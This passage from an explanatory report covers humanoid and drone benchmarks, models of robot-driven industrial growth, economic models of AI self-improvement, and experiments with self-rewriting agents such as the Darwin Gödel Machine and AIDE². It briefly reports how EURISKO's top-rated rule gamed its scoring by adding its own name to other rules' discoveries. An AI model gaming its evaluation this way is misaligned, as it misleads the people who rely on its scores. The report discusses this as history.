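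In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) spent less than an hour on a workstation training a drone controller called Swift in simulation. They used data from real flights to correct the simulation, then raced Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races. The human pilots coped better with the unexpected and could often fly on after a collision, which Swift had not been trained to do.

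Simulation also suits walking and balancing. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested a range of expressive walking styles on a real G1, which completed 120 of 125 trials. Most failures involved the most exaggerated styles. Robots are less reliable when they use their hands at the same time. *Whole-Body UMI* (2026) combined a G1's balance with manipulation skills that people had recorded using a hand-held gripper. The robot moved a bottle from a low shelf to a high one in 8 of 10 trials but was worse at tossing a ball into a basket, partly because its gripper opened late.

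Developers also use simulation to compare models quickly. Google DeepMind ran more than 90 per cent of its test episodes for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, because the models ranked in much the same order there as on real robots. It still needed trials on real robots to measure how well each model performed.

### Learning from a whole fleet

Robots in a fleet can learn from each other's practice if every robot uploads recordings, the company trains one model on all the recordings, and every robot downloads that model. This is slower than averaging weights during training, but the robots don't need fast connections to each other.

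Physical Intelligence has published one of the few direct measurements of the benefit. When it added data from a partner company, Weave, to the early training of a laundry-folding model, repeated missed grasps per load fell by 42 per cent, and the number of times a person had to step in fell by half. Ai and colleagues also trained their model on robots' own attempts, including failures. A version trained without those attempts did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, mainly because it was slower. But without the quality scores, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry.

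Driverless cars have practised far more than household robots. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in a study for the driverless-car company Waymo, compared the crash record of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with that of human drivers in the same areas. A typical American, driving about 13,500 miles a year, would need 4,200 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. This is good evidence that one widely copied driver can be safer than people, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of shared experience from that of better sensors, maps or simulation.

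### Hands, data and reliability

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and feels hard because humans are not very good at it.

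Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems now produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Yet one of the most advanced humanoids still fails to tie a rubbish bag more often than it succeeds. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from Google DeepMind's own charts. The same model weights controlled three kinds of robot hand.

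| Robot | Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arms, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6 |
| Franka arms, two-fingered gripper | Putting together sets of tools | 78.9 |
| Franka arms, two-fingered gripper | General picking and placing | 74.2 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7 |
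| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Using a dustpan | 32 |

The simple gripper was consistently good, but the SharpaWave hand, which has five fingers and 22 joints, succeeded less than half the time at every task except unscrewing a bulb. Screwing one in is probably harder because the robot has to line up the thread first. An ordinary adult could do every task in the table nearly every time without special training. Parada acknowledges that the robots are also slow.

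Part of the trouble is a shortage of data. The web supplies an enormous amount of text, but each robot recording takes a robot and usually a person to operate it. Videos of people can help with this, since Physical Intelligence found that robot models begin to learn from them after training on enough varied robot data. Spoken or written instructions can help too. Ai and colleagues had collected no robot data for cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but they got a robot through the task by giving it instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the human coach. If such methods keep improving, Moravec's paradox may reflect a temporary shortage of data more than a lasting limit.

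Robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind quoted in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Copying partly makes up for this, since a skill taught with 200 demonstrations can be copied to every robot of the same design.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a job. Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent for many familiar tasks, and 60 to 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A job of ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. If the robot can notice a failed step and retry it once, that rises to 90 per cent. But some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried. Battery life also limits mobile robots. Unitree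 advertises about two hours of use for the G1.

People are still much better than machines at varied work in untidy places, but machines are better at narrower tasks. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, although engineers had to program every movement in advance. Racing drones and driverless cars now outperform people in less predictable conditions, but neither has to handle objects.

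### Robots that build robots

Software can be copied as fast as its owners can get chips to run it, but each new robot has to be built in a factory from metal and motors. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining the ore and building the factories and power stations, their numbers could grow without any more human workers. This feedback loop, unlike the one in AI research, wouldn't require new ideas.

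Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast it could run. He used the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with records of their machinery and buildings, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if machines did all the labour. A simplified version with a single industry shows the logic. Let K be the stock of machines and buildings, v the number of years it takes to produce as much again (after replacing whatever wears out), and s the share of that output which goes into expansion. Then

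dK/dt = sK/v, and the doubling time is v × ln 2 / s.

If v is 1.2 years, the stock doubles in ten months when all the output goes into expansion and in 20 months when half does. Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year with everything reinvested, 20 months with half, and well under two years when he includes construction time. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output. Doing without fossil fuels lengthens it to nearly two years.

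Today's economy grows much more slowly because it lacks the workers to staff extra factories. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. The robots would be cheap. Not counting power and computing, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if charging, repairs and slow movement cut its output to a quarter of that, it would take only about six months.

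The build-out would start slowly because robots and the machine tools for making them are now scarce. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in four years and again in two more. Robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years.

One possible bottleneck is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had done the other tasks could move to that one. This assumes that they are willing, able and in the right place. Raw materials seem a weaker obstacle, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output, though he expects cheap oil to run out. Governments could also restrict robots. The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots,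 and many of the robots that Google's software might run on come from China. Binder thinks restrictions would delay the build-out, but that some country would eventually allow it because the profits would be so large.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for a bolder estimate, with doubling times as short as a week. In this scenario, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Binder's estimate is much better grounded because it uses production methods that already exist.

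But both estimates hold only if AI can do the work, and Binder concedes that current systems are not close to doing everything people can. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines, from handling radioactive material to performing surgery. But the expert operators who folded shirts through UR5e arms failed about one time in five on their first attempts, so an equally capable AI might need a lot of practice, or better robot hands, before it could run a factory.

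## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Robots could build more robots without any new ideas, but AI that does AI research has to keep finding new ones, and researchers tend to find the easiest first. Self-improvement therefore speeds up only if better AI increases the amount of research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Economists had already built a model of this problem to explain the growth of whole economies.

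### How research adds up

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the number of researchers. In the simplest model, each researcher raises A by a fixed percentage a year, so

dA/dt = δLA,

where δ is a researcher's productivity. A team of fixed size would then produce exponential growth, and a team twice as large would make A grow twice as fast. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that rich countries had hired far more researchers without growing any faster. His alternative, in the notation of the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is

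dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. The parameter β is positive because ideas get harder to find as A rises.

The exponents in this equation are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that hires 1 per cent more researchers gets about 0.5 per cent more improvements, and one that doubles the number of researchers gets only 41 per cent more.

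In this model, a team of fixed size slows down. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last, so a team that needs six months for the first doubling needs a year for the second and two years for the third. Keeping a steady pace requires an ever larger team. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found this has usually been the case in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

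### When the researchers are software

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, C, can run a number of AI researchers proportional to CA, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice the work. Substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β. The usual measure of this is the returns to research, r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, a doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles research. If r is below 1, each round of progress adds less research than the next round needs.

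When β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. This ratio is 0.71 if r is 1.5 and 1.23 if r is 0.7. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.4 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 6 months | 3 months |
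| Fifth | 13.8 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Tenth | 39 months | 6 months | 8 days |
| Total for all ten | 15 years | 5 years | 20 months |

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. Even at r = 0.7, where progress slows over time, the laboratory increases A about a thousandfold (ten doublings) in 15 years without buying more chips. With β at 1, a human team of fixed size would need more than 500 years.

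### Is r above 1?

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares his estimate of r with earlier ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated r from computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had already used chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined several fields of AI.

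| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

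Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

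This calculation oddly uses a λ above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas in Jones's model they get in each other's way. If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The broad conclusion still holds after this change, but it would not hold if r were below 1.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

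Full automation would also take the model far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Economists have checked its equations against growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. One reason the equations might fail at this scale, discussed in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that some research has to happen in sequence. If the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, extra researchers can't run the next one until the first is finished.

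### The time each round takes

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings occur within 20.5 months. Like Solomonoff, Ord doesn't take this infinity literally, but he considers the model useful if it fits a stretch of growth well.

Growth can also keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. Suppose the nth doubling takes 6/n months, so the doublings take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and so on. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time they take has no limit. Ord gets growth of this general kind from the equation dA/dt = A log A. The usual models exclude it because they make dA/dt a power of A.

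These mathematical models also assume that better AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to train and test an AI system before that system can help build its successor. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time from one AI system to the next the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

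Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so laboratories might keep shortening them. But if efficiency doubles and a laboratory halves the length of its run, the new model gets no more effective compute than the old one. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, which avoids a full run each time, though they don't know how far this can go.

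*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number like that of an epidemic. The number measures how much further progress an improvement makes possible, relative to the added difficulty of making that progress. If the number is 2 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than every six months, however much research happens in between.

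Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose an advance at one laboratory leads to further advances 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at a rival, and vice versa. Each laboratory's advances would shrink if it learned only from its own work, but together the two produce 1.1 times the original advance in the next round, so progress across the industry would accelerate.

Burtsev also warns against inferring a strong feedback loop from fast progress. A large rise in spending can produce fast progress without one, and a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices the acceleration.

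### A threshold of 15 per cent

The models so far assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a test that a company could apply while people still do much of it. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, and the first is r. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

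For the return to research, they estimate that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, which makes r equal to ln 3/ln 3, or 1. For the third term, they assume that a 1 per cent increase in efficiency goes with a gain of 0.065 points on the index, as a 1 per cent increase in training compute has historically.

Suppose each point on the index raises research effort by p per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds 0.065p per cent to research effort. If r is 1, this has to exceed 1 per cent to pass the threshold, so p must be greater than 1/0.065, or about 15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching models had made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

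To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

ln 4/16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the whole period, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

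The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17 per cent. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Ho that efficiency rises tenfold a year across the whole development process. Using this instead of threefold makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

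### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's model, one brilliant researcher can do the work of many mediocre ones, but enough mediocre ones can replace the brilliant one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

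His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

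For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in research staff of 0.86 (both in natural logarithms) and gets a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

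Tadepalli then drew values for all the inputs from ranges based on published evidence, repeating this 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. That share depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

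The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck depends partly on his definitions. An AI that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient, though most people would call it more capable. The capability estimate also assumes that long research tasks are like longer versions of METR's test tasks. If choosing a research direction is a different kind of problem, capability could be the bigger bottleneck.

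### Feedback through chips and money

A laboratory that sells better AI can use the income to buy chips, and AI can help design and make them. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of such economic loops to the strength of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops a combined strength of 0.4, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but their total strength of 1.1 would.

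*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studsies how research in different sectors can reinforce itself in this way. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. This shows how much a small amount of automation outside software could add, but the simulation is simple and the six-year figure is not a forecast.

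Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that a loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations before they can run more AI. These odds are judgements, and the piece gives only qualitative reasons for them.

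### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers could multiply without any increase in the chips available for testing their ideas. Whether this would stop an acceleration depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L in the formula

effort = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

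where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the weights are equal and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2.58, its research effort rises 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort barely doubles, and if σ is 0, it doesn't rise at all. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software alone can produce an explosion with σ below 1 only if ideas get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have caused one unaided.

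Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate was 2.58. But the biggest models also grew, so an experiment that tests an idea at close to full size now needs far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was about zero.

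One version of the model allows an explosion and the other practically rules it out. The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but if the ratio changed over the years, that could badly distort the result that practically rules out an explosion.

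Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments, as Eth and Davidson point out, but Chan and colleagues note that they reduce the compute needed for full-size training in the same proportion. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a laboratory can't run any more of them than before. It could run more if it got better at predicting full-size results from small tests. Researchers can already do this for some properties of models, and AI might extend it to others.

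### Gains that need ever larger models

Some of the efficiency gains from AI research may be available only to developers who keep buying chips. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the gains of the preceding decade and found little sign that new algorithms helped large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), took that estimate to imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and tried to reproduce it by experiment. They trained small models with and without the main innovations and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

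Most of the missing progress seemed to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolating to the much larger models of 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

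If compute stopped growing, much of this kind of progress might stop too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has more compute. An r estimated from years of rapid growth in compute would then greatly exaggerate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

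Gundlach and colleagues' result also rests on a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for ways to improve small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

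### Data and the work that people still do

Models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by training models on their own attempts that pass a test. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It suits biology less well, since the test may be a slow and expensive experiment on living cells.

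Some research tasks may resist automation altogether. Tadepalli's model gives a ceiling on research effort when AI labour is unlimited but people still have to do a share h of the tasks. The ceiling is

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could achieve alone, with σ now measuring how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for less on others. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and no task can make up for another, the ceiling is ten times, which is Amdahl's law again. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 it is about 370 times. The same remaining human work could therefore be a severe bottleneck or a minor one, depending on a number that he had to borrow from models of the wider economy.

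*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats physical work and equipment as a bottleneck on research in general. It assumes that thinking accounts for 70 per cent of research effort, so 100 times as much thinking raises total effort by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. If AI research had the same mix, an r measured while all inputs grew together would fall to 0.7 times its value once only thinking could grow. An r of 1.2 would become 0.84 and self-improvement would fade, while an r of 1.9 would become 1.33 and self-improvement would still accelerate.

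Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model, this holds because the human share of the work keeps shrinking before it can limit growth. But Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, so nobody can yet say whether real automation is fast enough.

### Thorstad's case for scepticism

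In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that a claim this strong needs correspondingly strong support, and that believers in an intelligence explosion have too little evidence for the kind of growth they assume. He also sees good reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

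The models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and most estimates of r are still near or above 1. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the estimates are so uncertain. His point about the slowest part of a process is harder to answer. If experiments and thinking substitute for each other as poorly as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, he is right about software on a fixed stock of chips.

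Growth must eventually end because of physical limits, but this doesn't establish how far it can go first. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, is a strong assumption, and they expect limits to take effect long before that point. But a thousandfold gain takes only ten doublings, so even a brief acceleration could change AI a great deal.

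Linear gains also appear in Cunningham and colleagues' data, where every doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Whether the loop will fade depends on how much each point adds to research, which these data don't show. If each point raised research effort by 15 per cent, steady gains on the index would produce exponential gains in research, but if each point added a fixed amount, the loop would eventually weaken. Thorstad's argument works well against anyone who treats an explosion as the natural result of building human-level AI. It is less persuasive as a reason to expect no explosion, since that also depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

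### Acceleration in some tasks but not others

Even if all these models are right about AI research, they may not apply to other kinds of work. Self-improvement requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but such AI may not be good at running a school or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research.

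Progress is most likely to speed up on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. An agent trying to shorten a training run can time the run to see whether it succeeded, and an agent working on mathematics can check its proofs with a proof-checking program. A school policy has no comparable test, since its effects may take years to appear and remain disputed afterwards. AI could therefore improve rapidly at mathematics and programming but slowly at work where people disagree about what counts as success.

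The same unevenness could slow AI research itself. By Amdahl's law, if training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can't double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates, then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations don't show that acceleration will last, partly because checking whether each new system is really better may take more and more resources.

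A narrow acceleration might still become a broad one. Today's models need a lot of practice or data to learn a new job, which is one reason they do best where they can practise easily. An AI that was very good only at optimising training algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples and update their weights while they work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible but that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

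## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

All the models in the previous section depend on how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research. Experimenters can study this on a small scale by letting an AI system change part of itself and measuring the result. Many such systems have become better at their tasks, but the gains compound only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

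Suppose an agent that fixes 20 per cent of the bugs in a test rewrites its own code and then fixes 30 per cent. To find out whether it is also a better improver, its developers could have the old and new versions each try to improve the same third agent, with the same number of attempts and the same compute. If both versions raise the third agent's score to 35 per cent, the rewrite has produced a better bug-fixer but not a better improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out this comparison for training procedures. Let J be a learner's score after training, P the old procedure and P′ the new one. The new procedure is better if

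J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)),

where both start from the same learner, L₀, and use the same resources. Few experiments make this comparison. As *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out, a system can go on producing better agents while its method of producing them stays the same.

### From proof to trial and error

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981, used rules of thumb to solve problems and could also create, change and score those rules. With its help Lenat won a national space-battle game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the field. But one of EURISKO's most highly rated rules had discovered nothing important and only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something. By contrast, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007), a theoretical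 design, may rewrite any part of its code only after proving that the rewrite will help it meet its goal, and such proofs are almost never practical.

Today's systems test changes instead of proving that they help. A system proposes a change, runs the changed version, checks the result, keeps the change if the result is good enough, and repeats the process. Experiments differ mainly in what they let the system change: the agent code around a model, the data that developers train the model on, the model's weights, or the software and chips that models run on. Agent code is the easiest place to start because testing a new version doesn't require training a model.

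### Agents that rewrite agent code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, one of them reads its own code and the logs of its failures, then writes a modified version. The new version takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive if it works at all. The archive keeps low-scoring agents too, because their descendants sometimes become the best.

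*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving systems, reports that the score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The overview also reports that when the experimenters had the original agent write all the modifications, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0 per cent. Trial and error with a fixed improver therefore accounts for 19 of the 30 points gained, and the other 11 may come from agents that had become better at modifying agents.

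This is some of the best public evidence that improving a system can make it better at making further improvements. The case is a favourable one, though, because modifying an agent is itself a coding task, and an agent that gets better at coding should get better at it. Getting better at coding may not make an agent better at choosing research directions. This kind of search also depends on luck, and only repeated runs could show how much of the 11-point gap is reliable.

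The company Weco announced a more ambitious system, AIDE², in July 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how it works. An inner agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and tries out changes until it has spent a fixed sum of money. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and writes a new version. The grade of an inner agent a is

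g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T,

where r₁ is the score of its solution to the first task, r₂ to the second, and so on for all T tasks. The scores come from data that the inner agent never sees. Because the budget is the same for every version, a version can't win by spending more.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven of them. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

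When a system picks the best of many versions, the winner's grade is often partly due to luck. If 99 versions were equally good and their measured grades varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade would on average be about 0.025 too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the new agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, which is strong evidence that the improvement was real. But progress wasn't smooth, since the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the benchmarks.

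Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included its whole history in many of its prompts. The final agent switched between five strategies and used summaries, which made its prompts up to about fifty times shorter and let it make more attempts. It also had a rule to guard against lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. They acknowledge that they can't tell which parts of the code matter.

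### The ignition test

In the main run, AIDE² kept editing its best inner agent but never used that agent to do the editing; the engineers' agent made all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues compared the two kinds of editor in a separate experiment they called the ignition test. They ran the outer loop three times with the agent from step 47 and three times with the engineers' agent. Each run lasted 50 steps and started from the same inner agent.

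The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. If that difference is real, the self-improved agent does this research twice as fast. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much, and more runs were too expensive.

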